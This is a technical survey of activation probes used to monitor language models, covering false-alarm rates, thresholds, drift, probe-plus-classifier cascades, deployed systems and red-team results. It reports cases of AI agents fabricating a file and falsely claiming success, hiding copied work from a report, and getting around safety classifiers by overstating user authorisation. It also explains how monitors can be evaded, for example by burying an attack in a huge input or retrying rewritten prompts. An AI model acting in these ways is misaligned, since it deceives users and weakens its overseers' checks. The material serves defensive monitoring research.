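If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, it will flag 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, of harmless 200-step episodes. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per step.

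In practice, errors are seldom independent. An unusual file might raise the score at every step where the agent has it open, so the alarms would cluster in a few episodes. Gao points out that without independence, the share of flagged episodes can be anywhere between p and np, or 0.1% to 20% in this example. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per episode from the rate per step.

The next table gives one monitor's false-positive rate for four units. It assumes independent errors, steps of 500 tokens, and users who each run five episodes a month.

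| Unit | Share of harmless units flagged |
|---|---|
| Token | 0.0002% |
| Step | 0.1% |
| Episode of 200 steps | 18% |
| User, over a month | 63% |

The operator needs the false-alarm rate for whatever the alarm acts on, such as the rate per task if it stops a task, or the rate per user if it suspends an account.

One solution, which Gao uses, is to set the threshold using only the highest score from each harmless episode. This accounts for both clustering and length, as long as future episodes are about as long as the ones in the sample. Smoothing also helps, and Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's output over a sliding window of tokens because otherwise a single token with a spuriously high score could flag a whole conversation.

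### AgentDecept

The unit makes a large difference to the results of *AgentDecept*, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The benchmark puts the agents under pressure, for example with orders from a supposed authority or with broken files. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename and told the user it had sent the printable label.

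The researchers recorded activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, as it processed transcripts of runs by Google's Gemini. In 37 of the test runs, Gemini made a false claim about what it had seen or done. A probe for such claims had an AUROC of 0.979. A combined detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943.

| False-positive rate | Recall for false claims | Recall for all three kinds of deception |
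|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The recall in this table is per run, but the false-positive rate is per turn. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If errors were independent, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless turns would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length, and one that flags 2% would flag about 28%. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate per run is therefore probably lower than 18.9%.

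The percentages are also imprecise, because 18.9% is only 7 of the 37 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. The probe also read a different model from the one that made the false claims, so the results may not apply to an operator who monitors an agent's own activations.

### High-stakes conversations and local data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between AUROC and recall for probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious consequences. This target is much broader than dangerous intent, since it includes a frightened patient's question about symptoms.

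The training data was about 8,000 examples written by GPT-4o. The test data came from six other datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and agents' use of tools. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. The best language model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone if false alarms directly affected users.

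Single words caused some of the false alarms. The probe classified a message about going through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". They had already removed training examples that a word-counting classifier could easily sort, but this precaution did not prevent the error.

Labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used help a lot. McKenzie and colleagues report in their summary of the study that 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any language model they compared. These figures don't measure recall at a strict threshold, where the gain could be larger or smaller.

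However, half of the added examples were high-stakes. An operator watching for dangerous intent can label many harmless conversations but might have only a handful of dangerous ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation using spam emails and the dishonest answers in the MASK benchmark. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and either the same number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

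Averaged over the five best probes, the larger number raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. It also raised AUROC by about 0.05 on both tasks, but that gain almost disappeared once the probes had 50 or more positive examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam emails. Using these to double the positive examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but using them to multiply the positive examples by ten or twenty made the probes worse. The researchers suggest the probes began to learn the language model's style.

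These results support keeping every harmless transcript that a red team produces, even if the team has only five real examples of the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the resulting probe would work in deployment, partly because spam is a much simpler concept than a hidden plan. Also, when the researchers tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3 points.

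### Setting a threshold

Suppose an operator scores 1,000 harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that ten of them exceed it. The measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

A more cautious operator might want 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the target, α. Gao explains how many harmless cases this takes. The strictest threshold that the sample can supply is its highest score. This threshold is too low only if all m cases happen to score below the level that a share α of harmless traffic exceeds, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability at or below 5% requires

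m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| Target false-positive rate | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. One of Gao's tests, in which an agent used a web browser to operate business software, had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% false-alarm target requires 29, so Gao set no threshold.

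Setting the threshold with the minimum number of harmless cases usually makes it stricter than necessary. On data from McKenzie and colleagues' study, Gao had 69 harmless cases and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, so the threshold had to be the highest score. The activation probe then flagged only 1% of harmless test cases and caught 50% of the high-stakes ones. In another test, with 372 harmless cases, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score and still meet the 5% target with 95% confidence. Collecting more harmless data can therefore improve recall without changing the probe.

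If the alarm threshold is always the highest score among harmless validation examples, the number of examples determines the false-positive rate. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of systems that detect intruders on computer networks, notes that a new harmless case exceeds the highest of N harmless scores with probability 1/(N + 1). For one detector, using less validation data raised the median number of false positives from 2 to 464, although its scores stayed the same.

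Many probes output a score between 0 and 1, but 0.5 can be a poor threshold because the score may not match the actual probability of danger. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes' scores were poorly calibrated and mostly too low. A probe that is well calibrated on training data in which half the examples are dangerous would still overstate the probability in deployment if only one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous.

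### Ordinary traffic and look-alikes

A false-positive rate holds only for the kind of traffic it was measured on. For example, the 1% rate that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used for their deception probe applies to ordinary chat, not to honest answers about an illicit trade. Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on ordinary traffic, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and long or multi-turn conversations.

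*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how far these rates can differ. Its main test has 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it after an attack. Schwarz built probes for five models using mean-difference directions, the kind red-teamers usually steer with. He trained the probes on obviously harmful requests and ordinary ones, and set thresholds meant to catch 95% of harmful requests.

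The probes had AUROCs above 0.99 on broad test data and flagged few of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound alarming. But they flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests in the matched pairs, where their AUROCs were only 0.70 to 0.86. Logistic regression and two nonlinear probes flagged fewer legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Probes trained on matched pairs separated harmful requests from legitimate ones in the three models where Schwarz tried this, so the failure seems to come largely from the training data.

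Look-alikes can account for most false alarms even when they are rare. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of look-alikes and 0.1% of other harmless conversations, and look-alikes make up 1% of traffic. Its overall false-alarm rate is 0.8%, and nearly nine in ten false alarms are look-alikes. The monitor would repeatedly flag the same people, such as nurses, novelists and security researchers.

### Why a threshold drifts

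Suppose the service in the last example becomes popular with security teams, and look-alikes grow from 1% to 5% of its traffic. The false-positive rate rises from 0.8% to 3.6%, even though the probe, the threshold and the scores for each type of conversation haven't changed.

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to two collections of prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe's false-positive rate rose to between 12% and 26%, depending on the model and the collection. Chance error from using only 200 prompts could plausibly account for a rate of up to about 9%, but not for most of the observed rates.

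Resetting the thresholds using real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% or less, but the probe caught fewer attacks. Its average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 77–95% across the four models to 40–71%. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall was 19–42%. The original recall was partly due to thresholds that were too low for real traffic.

Small changes in a threshold can also have large effects. Another detector, tested on Llama 2, caught 11% of one type of jailbreak at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Nearly all of those attacks scored within a narrow band, so a slight drift would determine whether the monitor caught all of them or almost none.

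Gao found drift between two sets of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether text planted in a tool's output can hijack an agent. A threshold meant for a 10% false-positive rate flagged 19% of harmless cases. A rate that high would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the two sets were alike. False-positive rates also varied by application. At a stricter threshold, a comparison monitor that read only text flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14% of those involving the messaging app Slack.

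A monitor can also fire less often than intended. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe that should have fired on 10% of positions in a text fired on 3.8% to 12.7%, depending on the kind of text. When the rate falls, the monitor may be missing more dangerous cases, and people are unlikely to report the problem.

An operator can watch for drift without labelling anything. If dangerous conversations are very rare, the share of all traffic that the monitor flags is almost equal to its false-positive rate. A jump from 1% to 3% means that harmless traffic has changed or that a large attack is under way, and reading a few dozen flagged conversations should show which. A steady share doesn't prove that recall hasn't fallen, so the operator has to test recall separately by running known dangerous examples through the monitor.

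### The cost of a false alarm

Whether a given false-positive rate is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Let B be the benefit of stopping one dangerous conversation and C the cost of acting on one harmless conversation. Acting on every flag is better than ignoring them all if

B / C > false flags / true flags

For the monitor in the opening example to be worthwhile, stopping a dangerous conversation would have to matter about 1,050 times as much as avoiding a false alarm. After the second check, it would have to matter only 12 times as much.

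False alarms do the most harm when the monitor blocks the response or action. A chat user loses an answer and may stop trusting the service, while an agent that stops halfway through a task can leave a customer's files or payments in an inconsistent state. Cunningham and colleagues write that the earlier system's 0.38% refusal rate and the computation it required made it less practical to deploy. Blocking makes the most sense before irreversible actions. A monitor that runs only then also scores each episode far fewer times, which lowers the false-positive rate per episode.

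Human review has little effect on the user but takes staff time. At five minutes each, 10,000 flags a day would take more than 800 hours to review, enough work for over a hundred full-time reviewers. The 109 flags that remain after the second check would take about nine hours. Reviewers who see one real case in a thousand may also start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents, which is a language model rather than a probe, raises few enough alerts for people to review. IT Brief UK reports that it reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end and sends suspicious ones to human reviewers. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a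 day, and many of those came from OpenAI's own red-teaming. None triggered the highest severity level. The low alert rate doesn't show what share of dangerous sessions the monitor catches.

If a flag only triggers another automatic check, the operator can accept many more false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues consider a rate of 20% to 40% reasonable for this purpose, and the first stage of one of Anthropic's systems sent about 10% of traffic to the next stage.

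Logging is the mildest response. A log can't stop an attack in progress, but it lets the operator look for users whose conversations get flagged repeatedly. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, only about 0.3% of harmless users with 100 conversations would collect five or more flags. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, would probably collect many more. A high count is a good reason to review an account, but not to suspend it automatically. The logs also contain private conversations, most of them harmless, so the operator should limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them.

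## Running a monitor on live traffic

Suppose a user pastes a large codebase into a chat and asks the model how to bypass the login page. The model has to process every token in the prompt before it can reply, which produces an activation for each token at each layer. A deployed probe uses these activations in four steps.

1. The software that runs the model takes each token's activation at the probe's layer and computes a score, such as w·h.
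2. It combines the scores so far into one number.
3. It compares that number with the threshold.
4. If the number is higher, it takes whatever action the operator has chosen, such as refusing the request or consulting a second monitor.

If the probe also monitors the model's answer, the software repeats these steps for every new token and can stop the model mid-sentence. The second step causes the most trouble because inputs can range from a dozen tokens to a million.

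### Combining token scores

Let s_j be the score of token j in an input of n tokens. Four common rules are:

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Average | (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n |
| Moving average | The highest m_j, where m_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·m_(j−1) and m₀ = 0 |
| Maximum | The highest s_j |
| Rolling window | The highest average of any k tokens in a row |

With α = 0.5, a common choice, each token counts half as much as the one after it, so the last four tokens carry 94% of the weight in the moving average.

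To see how the rules behave, suppose ordinary tokens each score −1 and a harmful request consists of 20 tokens that each score 3. A harmless input may contain one token that scores 5, perhaps an alarming word in a code comment.

| Input | Average | Moving average | Maximum | Window of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request plus 20 ordinary tokens | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Harmful request plus 9,980 ordinary tokens | −0.99 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
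| 9,999 ordinary tokens and one stray | −1.0 | 2.0 | 5 | −0.4 |

Averaging the token scores works on the short input, but on the long one the ordinary tokens pull the average down too far. Taking the maximum detects the request at any length, but ranks the harmless input above both attacks. Such false positives become more common as inputs get longer. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum flags 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000.

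The moving average reduces the effect of a stray token by only about half, so two or three in a row can still cause a false alarm. The rolling window handles stray tokens best, but a harmless ten-token description of an exploit can fill a whole window, and a longer input has more places for one to occur. The window can also miss an attack whose high-scoring tokens are too spread out. If only every fifth token scores 3 and the rest score −1, every window of ten averages −0.2.

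These rules all need little memory. The average needs a running total and a count, the moving average needs one number, and a window of ten needs the last ten scores.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems when they built probes to detect user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash that ask for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on about 3,200 labelled prompts, nearly all of them short. To test the probes on long inputs, they hid harmful requests before, after or between whole code repositories, and made harmless inputs the same way from ordinary coding questions. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

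To choose a threshold, they minimised a weighted average of the error rates on their validation datasets:

weighted error = Σ w_i·error_i / Σ w_i

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. The researchers chose these weights because real attacks are rare and because they could accept some false alarms on the harmless security questions.

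Besides linear probes, they tested attention probes, which pass each activation through a small neural network and learn how much weight to give each token. A variant called MultiMax has several scoring directions, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds the results. Their preferred design computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table gives error rates in per cent, with three language models for comparison.

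| Monitor | False alarms, short ordinary inputs | False alarms, long ordinary inputs | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.4 |
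| Attention in rolling windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 2.2 |

The averaged linear probe missed 99% of long attacks, as expected from the toy example. Switching to a moving average cut the miss rate to under 2%, but the probe then flagged nearly one in seven harmless long inputs. Dilution also affected the attention probe, because it gives every token some weight and a million small weights add up. Only the rolling-window design and a few similar designs kept both error rates low without training on long inputs. Training on long inputs also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

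The weighted error counts false alarms so heavily that the linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks scores better than the one that missed 1.7%. An operator who looked only at this figure might deploy a monitor that anyone could bypass by attaching a large file.

An attack direction would start out as a linear probe, so the two linear rows are the most relevant to it, though they may understate how well linear probes can perform. On other datasets, the researchers' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.94. The researchers attribute this gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Averaging would still dilute the signal even with better weights, and the researchers did not test a plain linear probe with rolling windows.

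They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It started from an attention probe and found, on its own, rules that take the highest value across tokens. Its best design performed about as well as the rolling windows, and the test could not detect a difference between them.

These results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. The probes detect whether a user is asking for help with an attack, a request that both an honest model and a scheming one could recognise. In the study they monitored only the user's input, and none of them came from a steering vector.

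### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

The rolling-window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, but makes somewhat more errors than Gemini Flash. A cascade gets most of the benefit of both by letting the probe settle the easy cases. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below t₀ | Harmless |
| Between t₀ and t₁ | Ask the language model |
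| Above t₁ | Harmful |

The cost per input is then

cost = cost of probe + f · cost of language model

where f is the share of inputs between the thresholds.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers sort labelled inputs by probe score and start by sending everything to the language model. They then hand inputs back to the probe from both ends, the lowest scores as harmless and the highest as harmful. Each input handed back changes the total error by

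(error if the probe decides) − (error if the language model decides)

At each stage, the method takes inputs from whichever end adds less error per call saved. Sometimes this reduces the error, because the probe is right about an input that the language model gets wrong. A cascade can therefore have a lower error than the language model alone while making fewer calls to it.

The best cascade with Gemini Flash as its second stage ran Flash on fewer than 10% of inputs and made fewer weighted errors than Flash did on all of them. Another cascade also made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap for most of these comparisons, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Gemini Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

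### Anthropic's cheap monitors

Anthropic's first classifiers against jailbreaks were separate language models that read the input and the output. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to reuse the main model's computation instead.

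Researchers trained monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. Two of the monitors were linear probes, one using the average and the other the moving average. For a third probe, they appended a question to the input asking whether it contained harmful biological information, and read the activation at the end of the question. They also retrained a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier.

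The comparison below matches each method with separate classifiers of various sizes. The compute figures are shares of the main model's compute. Those for the first two probes and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

| Method | Cost | Performed about as well as |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier that costs 0.6% |
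| Linear, moving average | 0.1% | Classifiers that cost 2% to 9% |
| Linear, after an added question | 3% | Classifiers that cost 2% to 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | A classifier that costs 25% |

The researchers scored the methods with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The added question takes more compute than the other probes because the main model has to process its tokens, and it showed no clear improvement over the moving average.

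They then built cascades with one threshold, where anything scoring below it passes as harmless and the rest goes to a classifier as large as the main model. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of that classifier alone and performed nearly as well. Like the cascade with two thresholds, it misses any attack that the probe scores as harmless, because that attack never reaches the second stage.

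### Constitutional Classifiers++

The system that Anthropic later tested on live traffic also monitors the model's answer. Some answers look harmless without the question. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a user defines "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" through riddles and asks how to combine them, and the model's poetic reply is a recipe for hydrochloric acid. Their monitor therefore scores the answer as the model writes it, using the whole exchange as context.

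Training such a probe raises a problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations may start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead weight the training error at each token t by

exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_t′/τ)

where z_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, τ is a constant and the sum runs over all positions. Tokens that the probe already considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can call the opening harmless without penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight. Red teams that average activations over whole transcripts face a similar problem, since most tokens in a deceptive transcript may be innocent. They could reduce it by marking where the deception occurs.

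In the final system, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads every layer and monitors all traffic. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Suppose the system blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the exchange continues. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the final score is 1.55 and the system blocks the exchange.

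Anthropic ran this system on production traffic for a month starting in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which the system scores conversations without affecting them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The table compares the system with its predecessors.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
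| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The first row is the researchers' own version of the older design, which refused far less often than the 0.38% reported for the original. The final system refused modestly less than this version and slightly more than the two systems without probes. The probe mainly helps by reducing compute eightfold from the third row to the fourth.

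That cut follows from how much compute each stage uses. In the cascade of two language models, the first uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. Replacing the first model with a probe removes almost all of that stage's compute. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units, about an eighth of 0.43.

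Even a probe that reads every layer takes little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 · 46 · 4,096), compared with about eight billion for a separate model with four billion parameters. The probe also adds little delay because it can produce its scores while the main model generates text.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' probe performed worse as it read fewer layers, so a red team's direction at a single layer would probably be a weaker first stage. Since reading extra layers takes so little compute, a red team that finds directions at several layers should keep them all.

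### When a probe improves on a text monitor

A probe and a text monitor are worth combining if they make different mistakes. Suppose both separate harmful from harmless inputs by d standard deviations, and their errors within each group have a correlation of ρ. If the errors follow bell curves, the average of the two scores separates the groups by

d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

For d = 3, the recall at a 1% false-positive rate is:

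| Monitors | Recall |
|---|---|
| Either one alone | 75% |
| Average of both, ρ = 0.9 | 77% |
| Average of both, ρ = 0.5 | 87% |
| Average of both, ρ = 0 | 97% |

Two language models that learned from the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second one helps little. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges and found that the probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than a smaller language model's did. Combining the probe with Haiku stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, which takes more compute. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for combining scores, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably didn't affect the result much.

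The probe probably helps because it draws on the computation of a much larger model than Haiku. The probe would add less to a stronger text monitor.

The Gemini models and the rolling-window probe also made different mistakes. Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks as the probe, but flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe. The probe missed fewer long attacks than any of the language models. Flash-Lite, the cheapest of them, missed more than half of the long attacks, which shows that text monitors also have problems with long inputs.

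Anthropic's probe was almost as good as the Haiku classifier at stopping attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. These false alarms matter little when the probe is only a first stage, but an operator who blocked conversations on its score alone would turn away more legitimate scientists.

It is less clear that combining probes with text monitors helps detect the model's own deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes caught far more sabotage than text monitors that saw only the agent's actions, but they did little better at detecting denials of hidden goals than the model's own probabilities of answering yes or no. An operator who also has the agent's reasoning should let the text monitor read it and then measure what the probe catches that the text monitor misses, since this overlap can't be worked out from each monitor's separate recall.

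### What deployed probes monitor

Fortune reported in February 2026 that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag cyber misuse as Claude generates its responses. By June, they were part of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model for general use. The *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the same cascade as Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious exchanges to a language model, which decides together with the probe whether to block them. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, where it expected the most serious abuse.

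When a request is flagged, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, usually answers it instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive, and Anthropic set the safeguards to trigger more readily. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because it counts sessions and covers several safeguards with broader targets.

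Even this milder action happened too often for some users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Many of the earlier flags had been on everyday questions, such as how to interpret lab results.

The cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes on ExploitBench, a test in which an agent tries to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But the flag came after 27 turns on average, and an agent may have done a lot of the work by then. An operator should therefore measure how much of a task an agent completes before the first flag, as well as the share of episodes flagged.

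All these safeguards concern what the user is trying to do. Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers to sort activity into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and a model's activity falls into the same category whether the model is only following a criminal's instructions or also shares the criminal's aims.

Anthropic does use probes to look for misconduct by the model itself, but the June system card describes running them on training transcripts. The probes covered dishonesty, reward hacking, awareness of being tested and various emotions, and Anthropic ran them on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. A Claude model grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems found this way, but never used the probe scores to reward or penalise the model.

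A probe for violating instructions flagged a transcript in which the user had asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base, but the model searched once, declared that there were no relevant papers and stopped. A probe for boredom happened to flag a coding agent that had copied from a reference solution and left this out of its final report. That flag was useful, but an operator could not have told from the probe's name what it had found.

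Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use its models is closer to deployment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that this monitoring caught cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases and a few related ones made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task, so a monitor for hostile goals might well have missed them.

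An experiment in the June system card also resembles the proposal to reuse steering directions. To find out whether the model was thinking about how its work would be graded, Anthropic compared the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" with the activations for versions that mentioned training and grading, and used the differences as probes. The researchers then sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and measured how closely their activations aligned with each probe. The activations aligned more closely with the probes in transcripts where a separate tool, which turns activations into English, had found signs that the model was thinking about a grader.

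They then steered the model away from vectors built from nearly identical prompts. The steered model was less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or announce that it was following instructions. It also received lower rewards for behaviour, which suggests that it had learned these habits because graders rewarded them.

So vectors of this kind can reveal and influence something that a large commercial model doesn't mention. The experiment used a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released, and it compared probe results between groups of transcripts. An operator could compute the same alignment on live conversations with almost no extra computation, but they can't tell from a difference between group averages whether any threshold would reliably pick out individual conversations.

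## Attackers, further training and the reliability of a probe

A probe that works at launch can fail later if users find prompts that get past it, people with access to the model change its weights, or the developer's further training shifts the activations that the probe reads. How serious each problem is depends on what these people know and control.

| Party | What they usually know | What they control |
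|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Its answers and refusals | Their prompts |
| Customer who fine-tunes a hosted model | The examples they supply | Part of the training |
| Insider or supplier of a new version | The weights, and perhaps the probe | The weights |
| Developer | Everything | The training, the probe and the threshold |

### Publishing an attack direction

A red team may want to publish its attack direction so that others can check the result. The direction is of little direct use to someone who can only send prompts to a closed model, because they can't see the activations needed to compute a score. Sadeghi and Becker's method of moving directions between models doesn't help them either, since it needs activations from both models.

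Anyone can run a copy of an open model and compute the scores, so publishing a direction saves an attacker some work. It may not save much, since directions are easy to find. If the operator has adjusted the vector for covariance, the deployed probe also differs from the published one, and the operator can keep the adjusted weights, the layer and the threshold private.

Secrecy is a weak defence, though, because details leak and persistent users learn from what the service refuses. An operator should therefore ask people who know how the monitor works to try to defeat it. Many tests don't do this. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, for example, evaluated their low-compute monitors on prompts from red-teamers who had attacked other classifiers and didn't know about the probes. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they are built into the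 model that the attacker is manipulating.

### Users who can only write prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors on two sets of disguised requests. They made the first by applying publicly known jailbreaks to harmful prompts. For the second, which they call automated red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful prompt, and another automatic check verified that the response was still harmful. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each monitor missed.

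| Monitor | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe in rolling windows (the preferred design) | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Linear probe, average | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 10.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The preferred probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than any of the language models but more of the rewritten requests. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so although it looks best overall, its low miss rates probably come from flagging almost anything on the subject.

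Users can also rewrite a request and try again. If attempts were independent, someone who sent five versions would get at least one past the preferred probe 94% of the time, and past Gemini Flash 69% of the time. Those five versions would also trigger about three flags from the probe or four from Flash, so an operator who reviews accounts has a much better chance of stopping this user than one who only blocks individual messages.

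Real attackers may do better than these figures suggest, because the rewriting model had only one attempt at each request. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite work arguing that preventing such attacks is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

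Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a bounty programme in which people attacked each of their four systems. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

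| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and language model | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

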